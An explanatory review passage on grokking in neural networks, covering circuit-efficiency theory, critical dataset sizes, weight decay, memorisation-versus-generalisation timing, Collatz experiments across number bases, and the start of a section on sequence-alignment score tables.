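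They explain the phases as a competition between the learned positions and the decoder. If the decoder learns much faster than the positions, it can attach the right answers to a random arrangement, so training puts little pressure on the positions to become orderly, and the network memorises. If a fast decoder is also under strong weight decay, it is too simple to fit even the training set, and the result is confusion. Comprehension occurs when the positions are learned faster than the decoder, but not too much faster, since an extremely slow decoder delays generalisation again. Grokking lies between comprehension and memorisation, and they regard it as a sign of badly chosen settings.

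The delay between memorisation and generalisation can disappear with no change in the data. In the transformer trained on addition modulo 53, strong dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, led to generalisation in under 1,000 steps and removed grokking. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) reports that at high learning rates, generalisation also came within 1,000 steps and overlapped with memorisation. The same four operations generalised at all six learning rates tested and the other two never did, so the learning rate affected when the network generalised but not which operations it could learn.

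The borders between phases are less certain than the phases themselves. Shabalin, Sadrtdinov and Shabalin (2023), in *[Re] "Towards Understanding Grokking"*, reproduced the phase diagrams for the toy network. They also repeated a test on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where Liu and colleagues had induced grokking by cutting the training set to 1,000 images and enlarging the starting parameters. They argue that the original memorisation phase in this test was grokking with an even longer delay.

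The amount of data affects which combinations of learning rate and weight decay lead to grokking. Tian and colleagues swept both settings on x^y modulo 997, letting x and y range over more and more values. Some combinations led to grokking when x and y took 197, 397 or 597 values, but none did at 97 or 797. With the harder modulus of 1997, no combination produced grokking at any of the seven sizes they tried, from 97 values to 1,997, and the outcome changed directly from memorisation to comprehension as the data grew. Their explanation is that a harder rule takes more data to learn, and by the time there is enough, there may already be too much for the network to memorise first. They ran each combination only once, so they could have missed narrow bands of grokking, but the results suggest that for some tasks no dataset size produces a long delay.

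## Modular addition and the cost of memorising

Varma and colleagues offer an explanation for modular addition, which the counting argument for ordinary addition does not cover. Their explanation relies on weight decay favouring small parameters. They derive a critical dataset size by comparing how large a network's parameters must be to memorise the training set with how large they must be to apply a general rule.

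### Why training goes on changing a fitted network

In this theory, a circuit turns the two input numbers into a score, called a logit, for each possible answer. The network converts the scores into probabilities, and the further ahead the correct answer's score is, the closer its probability is to 1. Once the correct answer leads on every training example, multiplying all the scores by any factor above 1 reduces the training error. But higher scores generally need larger parameters, which weight decay penalises, so training settles where a further increase would add as much to the penalty as it would take off the training error.

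Two circuits can produce the same scores on the training set with parameters of different sizes. Varma and colleagues call the circuit with the smaller parameter norm (the square root of the sum of the squared parameters) more efficient. When a more efficient general circuit begins to form after a memorising circuit has fitted the training set, shifting some of the score from the memorising circuit to the general one lowers the penalty on parameter size without changing the training answers. Training therefore strengthens the general circuit and weakens the memorising one, and held-out accuracy rises as a side effect.

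Whether the memorising circuit disappears completely depends on how fast the penalty grows with the scores. Varma and colleagues assume that multiplying a circuit's scores by w multiplies its norm by w^(1/κ). If κ is 2 or more, the total penalty is lowest when the most efficient circuit produces the whole score. If κ is below 2, every circuit keeps a share of the score proportional to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)), where P is the norm it needs to produce a standard score. With κ = 1.2, the exponent is −3, so a general circuit that needs half the norm of the memorising circuit produces eight times as much of the score.

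The theory gives three conditions that together produce grokking:

1. One circuit fits the training set and works on new examples, while another fits it and does not.
2. The general circuit is more efficient than the memorising one.
3. The general circuit is slower to learn.

Varma and colleagues tested the conditions in a simulation that replaced the neural network with two fixed lookup tables and trained only how strongly each table contributed. With all three conditions met, held-out error fell late. It never fell when they made the general table less efficient, and it fell together with the training error when both tables were equally quick to learn. Because the conditions were built in, the simulation shows that they are enough for grokking but not that real networks meet them.

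### Where the costs cross

The second condition depends on dataset size. A general circuit already gives the right answer to any example added to the training set, so it needs no extra parameters. A memorising circuit almost always gets the new example wrong and has to grow to fit it. With only a handful of examples, the memorising circuit is surely smaller. The two should be equal in size at some larger number of examples, called the critical dataset size.

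Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rule adds 1,000 to the sum of squared parameters and memorising adds 1 per example. Memorising then adds less than the rule until the training set reaches 1,000 examples, and more beyond that. Doubling the strength of weight decay doubles both penalties, so they are still equal at 1,000 examples. This is why Varma and colleagues predict that the critical size does not depend on the strength of weight decay, as long as there is some.

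The prediction relies on the theorem's simplifying assumption that κ is the same for every circuit. Stronger weight decay also lowers the scores at which training settles, and under this assumption the parameter norm each circuit needs shrinks by the same proportion. If the norm needed for memorising fell faster at low scores than the norm needed for the rule, the crossing would move.

Wang and colleagues later applied the same argument to facts, where the memorising circuit has to store each inferred fact separately.

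### Measuring the two costs

Varma and colleagues tested the theory mainly on addition modulo 113, with a one-layer transformer. They used the whole training set for every update, so each step was one epoch.

To measure the cost of memorising alone, they trained networks on random answers, which leave no rule to find. For the cost of the rule alone, they trained on large parts of the real table and kept networks whose scores came almost entirely (over 95 per cent) from the mechanism that Nanda and colleagues had found in grokked networks. That mechanism treats numbers as rotations around a circle and gives each possible answer c the score

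score(c) = sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) over a few frequencies k

Every term equals 1 when c is the correct answer. For a wrong answer, at least some terms are very likely to be much smaller.

They then varied the seed, the weight decay and the number of examples, and compared networks that reached similar scores. As the number of examples grew, the norm needed for a given score rose in networks trained on random answers but stayed level in networks that used the rule. Both findings match the theory, but the results varied widely between seeds. Some memorising networks were more efficient than some that used the rule, so the critical size must differ from run to run.

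Random answers are also an imperfect substitute for the real table. A network can memorise a + b and b + a together because their answers agree, but it can't do this when the answers are completely random. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, therefore gave both sums in each pair the same random answer. The test by Varma and colleagues probably overstates how hard it is to memorise real sums, so it is better evidence that memorising gets harder as the training set grows than it is for the size at which memorising becomes harder than generalising.

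### Losing the rule when examples are removed

If the number of training examples affects which circuit is more efficient, removing examples should reverse grokking, an effect Varma and colleagues call ungrokking. They trained networks on the full table until the networks had learned the rule, then continued training on a small part of it. When that part was below a certain size, accuracy on the removed cells collapsed, while accuracy on the remaining cells stayed perfect.

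The second phase contained nothing new, so this differs from the usual case in which neural networks forget old tasks while training on new ones. The rule still gave the right answer to every remaining example, so training error alone can't explain why the network lost the rule. The theory of Liu and colleagues doesn't predict this either, because positions that satisfy all the equations also satisfy any subset of them. Circuit efficiency does predict it, which makes ungrokking the strongest evidence for that explanation.

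Final accuracy changed sharply at a particular size of the reduced training set, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided. Nine other tasks, a mixture of modular arithmetic and permutations, gave similar results after 100,000 further steps. Accuracy fell in many of them, often to nearly zero, and for most the drop came at the same training-set size regardless of weight decay.

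As the reduced training set grew, the part of the network's score that came from the rule rose steadily relative to the rest, over six orders of magnitude. Accuracy depends only on which answer has the highest score, so this gradual change can produce a sudden change in accuracy.

### Partial generalisation near the threshold

Close to the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient. If κ is below 2, a network should then mix both and answer only some held-out examples correctly. To look for this outcome, called semi-grokking, Varma and colleagues trained networks with ten random seeds at each of 20 training-set sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, somewhat above their estimate of the threshold. At least six of the 200 runs ended in clear semi-grokking. In one example, held-out accuracy settled at 83 per cent.

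Semi-grokking is weaker evidence for the theory than ungrokking, because the theory also allows one circuit to take over completely and would have been consistent with no run semi-grokking. Only six of 200 runs semi-grokked, and even those may not have reached their final accuracy. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully. In one hand-picked run with 1,532 examples, accuracy reached about 55 per cent after 8 million epochs, stayed there for 10 million more, and then rose to 100 per cent as the parameter norm suddenly dropped. Varma and colleagues suspect that training had found a more efficient version of the rule, and they expect that many of the semi-grokking runs would generalise fully with more training.

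Huang and colleagues also found partial generalisation on addition modulo 113. In a network half as wide, held-out accuracy averaged over 11 seeds was middling with 2,000 to 3,000 examples and nearly perfect from about 3,000. The middling average could come from a mix of runs that generalised fully and runs that didn't generalise at all, but Huang and colleagues also show one run, with a narrower network, that generalised only partly.

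### One threshold at convergence, another within a budget

The prediction about weight decay concerns networks trained to convergence, whereas Power and colleagues measured what a network could learn within 100,000 steps. Their finding that weight decay more than halved the data needed for S5 therefore does not necessarily contradict the prediction.

In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir describe mathematically how the strength of weight decay, λ, affects timing. When λ is small, training first follows nearly the same path as it would without weight decay, until it reaches a solution that fits the training data. A slow drift towards smaller parameters begins only after a time proportional to 1/λ. With a tenth of the weight decay, the drift starts about ten times later, so an experiment can end before the model generalises.

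Kataria's formula gives a rough estimate of how much data this could appear to save. If the number of steps varies as D^(−2.04) × λ^(−0.64), then the training fraction needed to generalise by a given step is proportional to λ^(−0.31). Weakening weight decay tenfold therefore doubles the data needed. The formula includes no critical size at convergence, so this saving comes entirely from faster learning. In Kataria's runs, fewer than 60 per cent of the configurations with a weight decay of 0.1 generalised within 150,000 steps, compared with nearly all at 1.0 or above. Slower learning would produce such a difference even if the critical size at convergence were the same.

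Weight decay helps generalisation only up to a limit. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) trained a tiny transformer with increasing weight decay, and the share of seeds that generalised rose from 20 to 90 per cent and then fell to zero.

The budget makes a large difference to the measured threshold. Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, put the critical size for modular addition at about 25 per cent of the table, but a network trained by Varma and colleagues generalised fully from half that share after vastly more training:

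| Starting point | Share of the addition table | Training | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, modulus 107 (Singh and colleagues) | 20% | 30,000 steps | no generalisation |
| Random, modulus 113 (Varma and colleagues, one selected run) | 12% | 18 million steps | 100% |
| Already knows the rule, modulus 113 (Varma and colleagues) | 6 to 8% | to convergence | about 70% |

The last row is a problem for both the theory and the measurements. A network that already knew the rule kept about 70 per cent accuracy with 800 to 1,000 examples, while a randomly initialised one needed around 2,000 to reach the same accuracy. If the critical size depended only on the task and the network, the two figures should agree. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical size is an "oversimplified" concept, because the starting parameters and the course of training affect which circuits the network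 finds.

The lower figure is probably closer to the true crossing. On small training sets, networks that started with the rule reached a lower training loss than those that started randomly, so the random starts had not found the best available solution. Because random starts can miss the best solution, the evidence on weight decay is also a poor guide to how much data a new network needs in practice. Varma and colleagues tested the effect of weight decay's strength through ungrokking, where the network doesn't have to discover the rule first.

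Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, give the network's starting point a central role in grokking. In their account, a network can be stuck in a poor solution until random noise from training on small batches carries it over a barrier to a better one. They started linear networks in such a state. With 25 training samples, held-out error stayed high for about 1,500 epochs and then dropped sharply, even though these networks could not memorise the samples.

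However, training error dropped at the same moment, whereas in grokking, networks fit their training set before they generalise. Varma and colleagues also got grokking while using the whole training set at every step, which leaves no batch noise. Escape by noise may explain some delays, but it can't generally explain the delays they saw.

### Grokking without weight decay

Varma and colleagues call the reliance on weight decay the biggest limitation of their theory, since grokking also occurs without weight decay. They suggest that gradient descent itself favours efficient circuits and that weight decay adds to this effect. If so, weaker weight decay would slow grokking but not prevent it.

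*On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan, 2026) gives some mathematical support for this. It studies a simple classifier that separates two groups of points, trained by gradient descent without weight decay. The classifier's weights gradually turn towards the direction that separates the groups by the widest margin for a given norm, which is very close to efficiency in the sense used here, though the norm keeps growing. Held-out accuracy can still lag far behind training accuracy, but in this model the delay comes from a constant term that gradient descent corrects slowly, rather than from a switch between two circuits.

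Singh and colleagues reject the efficiency explanation. They trained a network on addition modulo 113 until it grokked, then used it as a teacher for a second network on addition modulo 107. They trained the second network to match both the teacher's probabilities and the correct answers, a method known as distillation. Trained on 20 per cent of the addition table, it generalised quickly even without weight decay, while its parameter norm kept rising. They conclude that neither weight decay nor a falling norm is necessary for grokking.

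That conclusion is right, but it counts against the theory less than they claim. A circuit is more efficient if it needs a smaller norm to produce a given score. Without weight decay, nothing stops the scores and the norm from growing together, so a rising norm doesn't show that the general circuit is less efficient. To show that, they would have had to compare the two circuits at equal scores. The teacher also provided help that an ordinary training set does not contain. With neither a teacher nor weight decay, their networks failed to generalise within 15,000 steps, even when trained on 30 per cent of the table.

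With weight decay, the norm usually falls. Kataria tracked it in 14 runs with a clear delay, and in all of them it was lower when the network generalised than when it had fitted the training set, typically by more than half. It is harder to establish cause and effect. A shrinking norm might bring the network to a region where it can generalise, or the network might first find an efficient circuit, which then allows the norm to shrink. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) finds that both explanations are partly right. After grokking, weight decay may hardly matter. In *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026), removing it from a network that had grokked a task with brackets lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points.

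Weight decay may also help by preventing rounding errors and by stopping training from reducing the loss merely by scaling up the network's outputs, which *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) describes as its main roles. This could explain why generalisation often stalls without weight decay, but not why a network loses a rule it has already learned when examples are removed. This explanation therefore supplements the efficiency argument more than it replaces it.

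### Why plentiful data can remove the delay

Efficiency sets a lower limit on the data needed for grokking. The upper limit, above which the delay disappears, must come from the third condition, that the general circuit is slower to learn. Varma and colleagues do not explain why it is slower. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) find that a network's internal representations improve gradually from early in training, while its final layer adapts faster to the training examples. The general circuit is therefore already developing before held-out accuracy improves.

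Song and Ye measure the cost of memorising in time instead of parameter size. They trained transformers on random answers and found that the number of epochs needed to fit them depended mainly on how much of the network's storage capacity the answers took up:

epochs to memorise ≈ 12 × e^(11.1f)

Here f is the information in the answers divided by the network's estimated capacity. Raising f from 0.1 to 0.2 triples the time needed to memorise, from about 37 epochs to 111. For a given network, more examples raise f, so memorising quickly becomes slower, but generalising usually becomes faster as the network sees more of a table. Once generalising is faster than memorising, the network no longer memorises first, and the grokking delay disappears.

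Song and Ye tested this comparison by training networks of different sizes on half the table for division. When networks generalised in less time than they took to fit an equally large set of random answers, there was no consistent delay, even if they had enough capacity to memorise everything. The network size at which the two times crossed tracked the size of the smallest network that grokked with every seed, but with a systematic offset. The measurement may account for part of this offset, since a network can memorise some examples while learning the rule for division.

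## What moves the threshold: number base, modulus and model size

The critical dataset size depends on the number base, the modulus and the size of the network, as well as on the rule. Writing the same numbers in a different base can change it more than tenfold. Some of these factors also affect whether generalization is delayed once there is enough data.

### The same rule in different digits

Gomezjurado Gonzalez trained transformers to compute one step of the Collatz sequence, which replaces an integer n with n/2 if n is even and 3n + 1 if n is odd. The network reads the digits of n in some base and writes the digits of the result. An answer counts as correct only if every digit is right. She drew the training integers at random from 1 to 200,000 and ran each combination of base and training-set size with two seeds.

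In bases 6 and 8, every run fitted its training set within 1,500 steps. Held-out accuracy passed 90 per cent at about the same time if the training set contained enough integers. With smaller sets, it climbed over tens of thousands of steps or was still below 90 per cent when training stopped at step 30,000. This threshold lay between 4,000 and 8,000 integers in base 8, but near 500 in base 6.

The difference comes from carries. For example, n = 173 is 445 in base 6 and 255 in base 8. To compute 3n + 1 in either base, we start from the last digit. We multiply each digit by 3, add the incoming carry and divide by the base, then write the remainder and carry the quotient to the next digit. The "+ 1" acts as the first carry.

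| Digit | Base 6 (445) | Base 8 (255) |
|---|---|---|
| Last | 3 × 5 + 1 = 16: write 4, carry 2 | 3 × 5 + 1 = 16: write 0, carry 2 |
| Middle | 3 × 4 + 2 = 14: write 2, carry 2 | 3 × 5 + 2 = 17: write 1, carry 2 |
| First | 3 × 4 + 2 = 14: write 2, carry 2 | 3 × 2 + 2 = 8: write 0, carry 1 |
| Result | 2224 | 1010 |

Both results are 520. Changing the last digit of n from 5 to 1 makes n = 169 in either base, and the result becomes 508. In base 6 this is 2204, which differs from the previous result in only one digit. In base 8 it is 774, so every digit of 1010 has changed.

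When a number is multiplied by 3 in base 6, the carry out of each digit doesn't depend on the carry into it. For example, a 4 gives 12, 13 or 14, depending on the incoming carry, and each of these contains two sixes. In base 8, a 5 gives 15, 16 or 17, and 15 contains one eight while 16 and 17 contain two. A carry can therefore travel through a run of 5s and 2s to the first digit. This can't happen in any base divisible by 3, because three times any digit is then at least 3 below the next multiple of the base, and the incoming carry is at most 2.

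Gomezjurado Gonzalez quantifies this with a "carry measure". For a random digit, each incoming carry gives a probability distribution over outgoing carries. The measure is the largest total-variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) between any two of these distributions. It is 0 when 3 divides the base b, and 1/b for the other bases she tested.

Before training, she wrote down what two explanations predicted. If short inputs were easier, base 8 should need fewer integers than base 6. If carries mattered, base 6 should need fewer. Carries won clearly:

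| Base | Integers needed for 90% accuracy (average of two seeds) | Carry measure | Digits in 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | about 410 | 0 | 7 |
| 12 | about 1,700 | 0 | 5 |
| 24 | about 2,030 | 0 | 4 |
| 16 | about 5,460 | 1/16 | 5 |
| 8 | about 6,230 | 1/8 | 6 |
| 2 | about 7,330 | 1/2 | 18 |

Bases that are multiples of 3 might be easier for some other reason, so she repeated the experiment with 5n + 1, for which the carry measure is zero in bases divisible by 5. Base 10 then needed only about 470 integers, while base 6 needed about 10,000, which is about 24 times as many as it needed for 3n + 1. This is strong evidence for the carry explanation, because only the multiplier changed and the digits and inputs stayed the same. Integer division by 3 gave a similar split. Bases 6 and 12 needed about 430 to 530 integers, and the other four bases needed 2,400 to 3,700.

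The errors also fit this explanation. Just below the threshold, networks in bases 2, 8 and 16 were nearly perfect on even integers, which can be halved using only neighbouring digits, and much worse on odd ones. In bases 8 and 16, accuracy on odd integers fell as the longest run of carry-sensitive digits grew. She had not planned this analysis.

The carry measure is zero for both base 6 and base 24, so it doesn't explain why base 24 needs five times as many integers. Gomezjurado Gonzalez noticed afterwards that the number of integers needed rises with the number of digit symbols. This would make sense if the network has to learn what each pair of neighbouring digits does, because base 6 has 36 such pairs and base 24 has 576, but she has not tested this explanation.

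### More possible answers

Ootani instead varied the number of possible answers. The network was Glimmer-1-Base, a published language model with 11,856 parameters and chance-level scores on standard benchmarks. The main tasks combined four digits from 0 to 9, as in (a × b + c × d) mod M, so there were 10,000 cases whatever the modulus M. A run counted as a success if held-out accuracy ever reached 70 per cent.

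| Task | 5% of cases | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a × b + c × d) mod 7 | 0 of 3 seeds | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| (a × b + c × d) mod 9 | not run | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| (a × b + c × d) mod 10 | not run | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| (a + b) × (c + d) mod 10 | not run | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Three to five seeds are too few to place a threshold, but runs with ten seeds show the same pattern. With 2,000 training cases, all ten seeds succeeded on both formulas modulo 8, but modulo 10 only four succeeded on the sum of products and three on the product of sums. With 3,000 cases, 39 of the 40 runs succeeded. Changing the modulus therefore mattered far more near the threshold than changing the formula.

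The pattern was less regular on a smaller task, (a × b + c) mod M, which has 1,000 cases. With 60 per cent of the cases in the training set, every seed succeeded for M from 5 to 8, half succeeded for M = 9 and three of ten succeeded for M = 10. With 30 per cent, all ten seeds succeeded for M = 6 but none did for M = 5. Ootani suggests that 5 is a special case because it divides the ten digits evenly.

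Ootani concludes that the threshold depends mainly on the number of possible answers. However, the modulus also changes how many inputs are distinct. Modulo 7, the digits 7, 8 and 9 are equivalent to 0, 1 and 2, so four digits give only 7⁴ = 2,401 distinct problems, compared with 10,000 modulo 10. A random tenth of the cases then contains exact equivalents of about 39 per cent of the held-out cases. The experiments don't separate this effect from that of the number of answers. It can't fully explain the threshold, though, because equivalents are even more common modulo 5, where no seed succeeded at 30 per cent.

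The maximum number of training steps also varied with coverage. Ootani set the limit in epochs, with 16 cases per batch, so a training set of 4,000 cases could have eight times as many steps as one of 500. Some runs at low coverage may therefore have failed because training stopped too soon. This problem doesn't affect comparisons between moduli at the same coverage.

Chance matters a great deal near the threshold. Ootani trained 300 seeds on a + b modulo 10 with one processor thread and again with four, which changes only the order in which the computer adds numbers, and so the rounding. The number of successes rose only from 74 to 81, but 49 seeds switched between success and failure. A success rate over many seeds is therefore more informative than any single run. Training accuracy was only briefly ahead of held-out accuracy in these networks, so the results concern whether a network generalises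 more than how long generalisation is delayed.

Splitting a problem into smaller tables can also reduce the number of examples needed. Ootani trained one network on 160 cases of (a × b + c × d) mod 10, 1.6 per cent of the total, and it failed with every seed. He then split the problem between two networks, training one on 80 products and the other on 80 sums, so that each saw 80 per cent of its own 100-case table. With a weight decay of 0.1, the pair succeeded with all ten seeds. Training a single network to write out the intermediate results did not help, so the advantage came from seeing more of each table. But much of the pair's success was memorisation, because the adding network often did badly on the few sums it had not seen.

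### Size against fraction when the task grows

The Collatz experiments suggest that a larger task needs more training data, but that the amount needed grows more slowly than the number of possible cases. In some earlier base-8 runs, Gomezjurado Gonzalez drew integers from 1 to 10,000, and a network trained on 2,000 of them reached 90 per cent accuracy at step 30,000. The threshold for that number of steps was therefore about 2,000 integers, or 20 per cent of the range. When the range was 20 times as wide, the threshold was about 6,200 integers, or 3 per cent. The comparison is rough because the earlier runs used one seed per size and a longer learning-rate schedule.

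Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, derive a pattern of this kind for addition modulo p. In their explanation, the parameters of a wide network move so little early in training that it behaves like a kernel method. A kernel method has a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, and it scores a new input by a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples. Training in this kernel regime adjusts only the weights in this sum. Later, the parameters move far enough to change the similarity measure itself, which is called feature learning.

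In the kernel regime, the network needs a constant fraction of the table, however large the table is. The argument relies on the symbols being arbitrary:

1. A randomly initialised network has no way to tell one symbol from another, so shuffling the names of the rows, columns and answers makes no difference to how well it learns on average.
2. A network that can learn the addition table must therefore learn every shuffled version of it equally well.
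3. With a fixed similarity measure, n examples allow only weighted sums of n fixed patterns. These can't come close to most of the shuffled tables unless n is proportional to the number of cells, p².

Mohamadi and colleagues prove that with fewer than C × p² examples, for some constant C, the expected squared error is at least half that of a network that outputs zero for everything. They give no practical value for C. They also leave open whether a network trained on so few examples could still answer correctly, since the right answer can have the highest score even when the scores are far from their targets.

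After feature learning, far fewer examples can be enough. The result applies to a two-layer network that fits its training set with a large margin, meaning that the correct answer's score is well ahead of the next best for parameters of a given size. Leaving out constants and logarithms, its error rate on the whole table is at most

√(p^(5/3) / n)

so the number of examples it needs grows no faster than p^(5/3). As a fraction of the table, that is p^(5/3) / p² = p^(−1/3), which shrinks as p grows:

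| p | Cells in the table | p^(5/3) | Fraction of the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | 12,769 | about 2,640 | 21% |
| 997 | 994,009 | about 99,500 | 10% |

The number of examples rises 38-fold while the fraction halves, so the larger task would look easier in a study that reports only fractions and harder in one that reports only numbers of examples.

These percentages describe how the requirement grows, not how much data a real network needs. If every omitted constant were 1, the formula would allow an error rate of 45 per cent for p = 113, even with as many examples as the table has cells. The formula is also an upper bound, so fewer examples might be enough. In their own experiments, Mohamadi and colleagues used twice p^(5/3) examples, which is 41 per cent of the table for p = 113.

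The gap between the two requirements is one possible reason for grokking. A training set can be too small for generalisation in the kernel regime but large enough after feature learning, so the network fits the examples early and generalises only once its features change. In experiments with two-layer networks and a one-layer transformer, the similarity measure hardly changed until the network had fitted its training set, and then changed sharply. Starting with much smaller parameters made generalisation slower but removed the delay between fitting and generalising, because the network had to leave the kernel regime before it could fit the examples.

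The power 5/3 is not a property of modular addition itself. Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, study networks whose hidden units compute sines, which suits a task that repeats every p steps. For such networks with a small fixed width, a number of examples proportional to p is enough, apart from logarithmic factors. They also prove that the usual training methods need at least a constant times p examples. This is plausible, because a network can't learn which symbol stands for an answer that never appears in training. The first result applies to any network of this kind that fits its training set, but it doesn't establish how easily training finds one.

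### The race between memorising and generalising

How long the delay lasts also depends on how fast a network can memorise, which the results of Mohamadi and colleagues don't cover. Song and Ye measured generalisation and memorisation times separately in small two-layer transformers. They measured generalisation time by training a network on half the table for division modulo p and counting the epochs until held-out accuracy reached 99 per cent. They measured memorisation time by training the same kind of network on an equal number of examples of random symbols with random answers, and counting the epochs until training accuracy reached 99 per cent. They repeated this for ten primes from 97 to 139, with ten seeds for each size of network.

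The smallest networks learned neither the examples nor the rule. The others showed a delay in every seed only once they were large enough to memorise about as fast as they generalised. Across the ten primes, the network size at which this delay began had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the size at which the memorisation and generalisation times crossed, but was typically about 32 per cent smaller.

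Song and Ye fitted a formula to each time. P is the number of parameters, and f is again the share of the network's capacity that the random answers fill:

epochs to generalise ≈ 8.02 × 10⁸ × p^(−0.45) × P^(−1.11)

epochs to memorise ≈ 2.94 × e^(15.5f)

f = ½ × p(p − 1) × log₂(p + 2) / (0.785 × P)

The constants for memorising differ from those in their formula for the full range of networks because they fitted this version only where f was at least 0.22.

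A larger modulus slows memorising sharply, since the number of answers to store grows roughly with p² and the time grows exponentially with f. Generalising takes slightly fewer epochs. By the formula, raising the modulus from 97 to 199 cuts the epochs by 28 per cent, but each epoch has about four times as many examples, so the network takes about three times as many steps. This doesn't affect the comparison between memorising and generalising times, because both count epochs over training sets of equal size.

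Putting numbers into the formulas shows how the order can change:

| Modulus p | Parameters | Epochs to memorise | Epochs to generalise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | 200,000 | 212 | 124 |
| 113 | 400,000 | 25 | 57 |
| 197 | 1 million | 54 | 16 |
| 197 | 2.6 million | 9 | 6 |
| 197 | 10 million | 4 | 1 |

For p = 113, doubling the network from 200,000 parameters to 400,000 makes memorising faster than generalising, so a delay should appear. For p = 197, memorising is slower at every network size, though the gap is smallest at about 2.6 million parameters. The crossover disappears at p ≈ 168, with a 95 per cent interval from 149 to 193. Song and Ye predict that beyond that point, no size of network will show a delay in every seed when it trains on half the table.

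### Where the delay ends, generalisation continues

The prediction is that the delay disappears beyond the critical prime. The networks still learn to divide, and most reach high held-out accuracy no later than they fit their training set. Song and Ye trained 180 networks of 18 sizes on division modulo 197. Of these, 146 had no delay, 31 had delays of one to six epochs, and three reached neither accuracy threshold.

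The predicted boundary of p = 168 was only approximately right. Above it, five combinations of prime and network size still showed a delay in all ten seeds: three at p = 173, one at 181 and one at 191. None did at 193, 197 or 199. A single seed without a delay disqualifies a network size, so an additional size at p = 197 didn't count even though eight of its ten seeds had short delays. At p = 149, five seeds of one large network had an average delay of 36 epochs, although at least one of the five had no delay.

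As the theory predicts, the delay returned at p = 197 when the networks trained on less of the table. It first appeared in all five seeds at about 760,000 parameters with 40 per cent of the table, and at about 107,000 with 25 per cent. The critical prime therefore depends on the training fraction, and grokking can still occur on larger moduli with less data.

The formulas are less reliable than the trend. At the critical prime, they rely on values of f near 0.07, well below the range used to fit the memorisation formula. When Song and Ye measured the two times directly for six primes from 173 to 197, the average times crossed for all six, although the formulas have no crossing there. Across those six primes and five smaller ones, comparing the average times correctly predicted whether every seed would show a delay in 77 of 106 cases.

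The accuracy measurements also favour a finding of no delay, because each network's training accuracy was measured with dropout on and its held-out accuracy with dropout off. When the answers were random, measuring training accuracy with dropout off showed memorisation happening 2 to 14 times sooner. Some networks that appeared to generalise as soon as they fitted their training set had therefore probably fitted it earlier. Measuring both accuracies with dropout off could move the critical prime a long way, though memorising should still become slower as the table grows.

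### Larger networks can need fewer examples

In the race between memorising and generalising, a larger network can introduce a delay. On the Collatz task, it also lowered the amount of data needed. Gomezjurado Gonzalez trained networks of three sizes on 3n + 1:

| Parameters | Integers needed in base 6 | Integers needed in base 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 million | about 750 | about 6,500 |
| 11.1 million | about 410 | about 6,200 |
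| 44.2 million | about 370 | about 4,000 |

Increasing the number of parameters sixteenfold halved the training data required in base 6 and cut it by almost 40 per cent in base 8. Switching from base 8 to base 6 reduced it by far more at every model size. Zhu and colleagues found the opposite effect of model size in text classifiers, where larger models needed more data.

The lower threshold may partly reflect faster generalisation, since all these thresholds depend on a limit of 30,000 training steps. In a separate base-8 experiment, a network trained on 1,000 of the integers from 1 to 10,000 did not generalise until about step 44,000.

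Reusing part of that network reduced the training data needed for high accuracy. Gomezjurado Gonzalez continued training the network to step 500,000, froze the half that reads the input and trained a new output half on 1,000 integers. This gave 96 per cent held-out accuracy, compared with 27 per cent when the frozen input half was random and 37 per cent when the whole network was trained from scratch. With 50,000 integers, the advantage disappeared, and the network trained from scratch was the fastest to reach 99 per cent.

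## Sequence alignment tables: where more examples slow learning

Once a training set is large enough for a network to generalise, more examples usually speed up learning, as they did for tables of binary operations. But in experiments by So and colleagues, networks learned to align pairs of short strings in the fewest steps when the training set was of intermediate size. Networks trained on larger sets also generalised, but took more steps.

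### Filling in a score table

In 1970, Needleman and Wunsch published an alignment method for comparing proteins. It lines up two strings, allowing gaps, to get the highest total score. In the version used here, a match scores 5, a mismatch −4 and a gap −5. Each string has five letters from an alphabet of four, which gives 4^10, or 1,048,576, possible pairs of strings.

The method works through a table of six rows and six columns. Each cell holds the best score for aligning the letters up to that row with the letters up to that column. This is the table for GATCA and GTCAT:

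| | – | G | T | C | A | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | 0 | −5 | −10 | −15 | −20 | −25 |
| G | −5 | 5 | 0 | −5 | −10 | −15 |
| A | −10 | 0 | 1 | −4 | 0 | −5 |
| T | −15 | −5 | 5 | 0 | −5 | 5 |
| C | −20 | −10 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| A | −25 | −15 | −5 | 5 | 15 | 10 |

The top row and left column contain only gaps, so they are the same for every pair of strings. Each of the other 25 cells depends on three neighbours:

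M(i, j) = the largest of M(i−1, j−1) + s, M(i−1, j) − 5 and M(i, j−1) − 5

where s is 5 if the two letters match and −4 if they don't. For the cell where G meets G, the options are 0 + 5 = 5 from the diagonal and −5 − 5 = −10 from above or from the left, so the cell is 5. In the next cell to the right, G meets T. The diagonal gives −5 − 4 = −9, the cell above gives −15 and the cell to the left gives 5 − 5 = 0, so the answer is 0. In the cell below that one, A meets T, and the diagonal wins with 5 − 4 = 1. The bottom-right cell gives the score of the best full alignment, which is 10 here, from four matches and two gaps.

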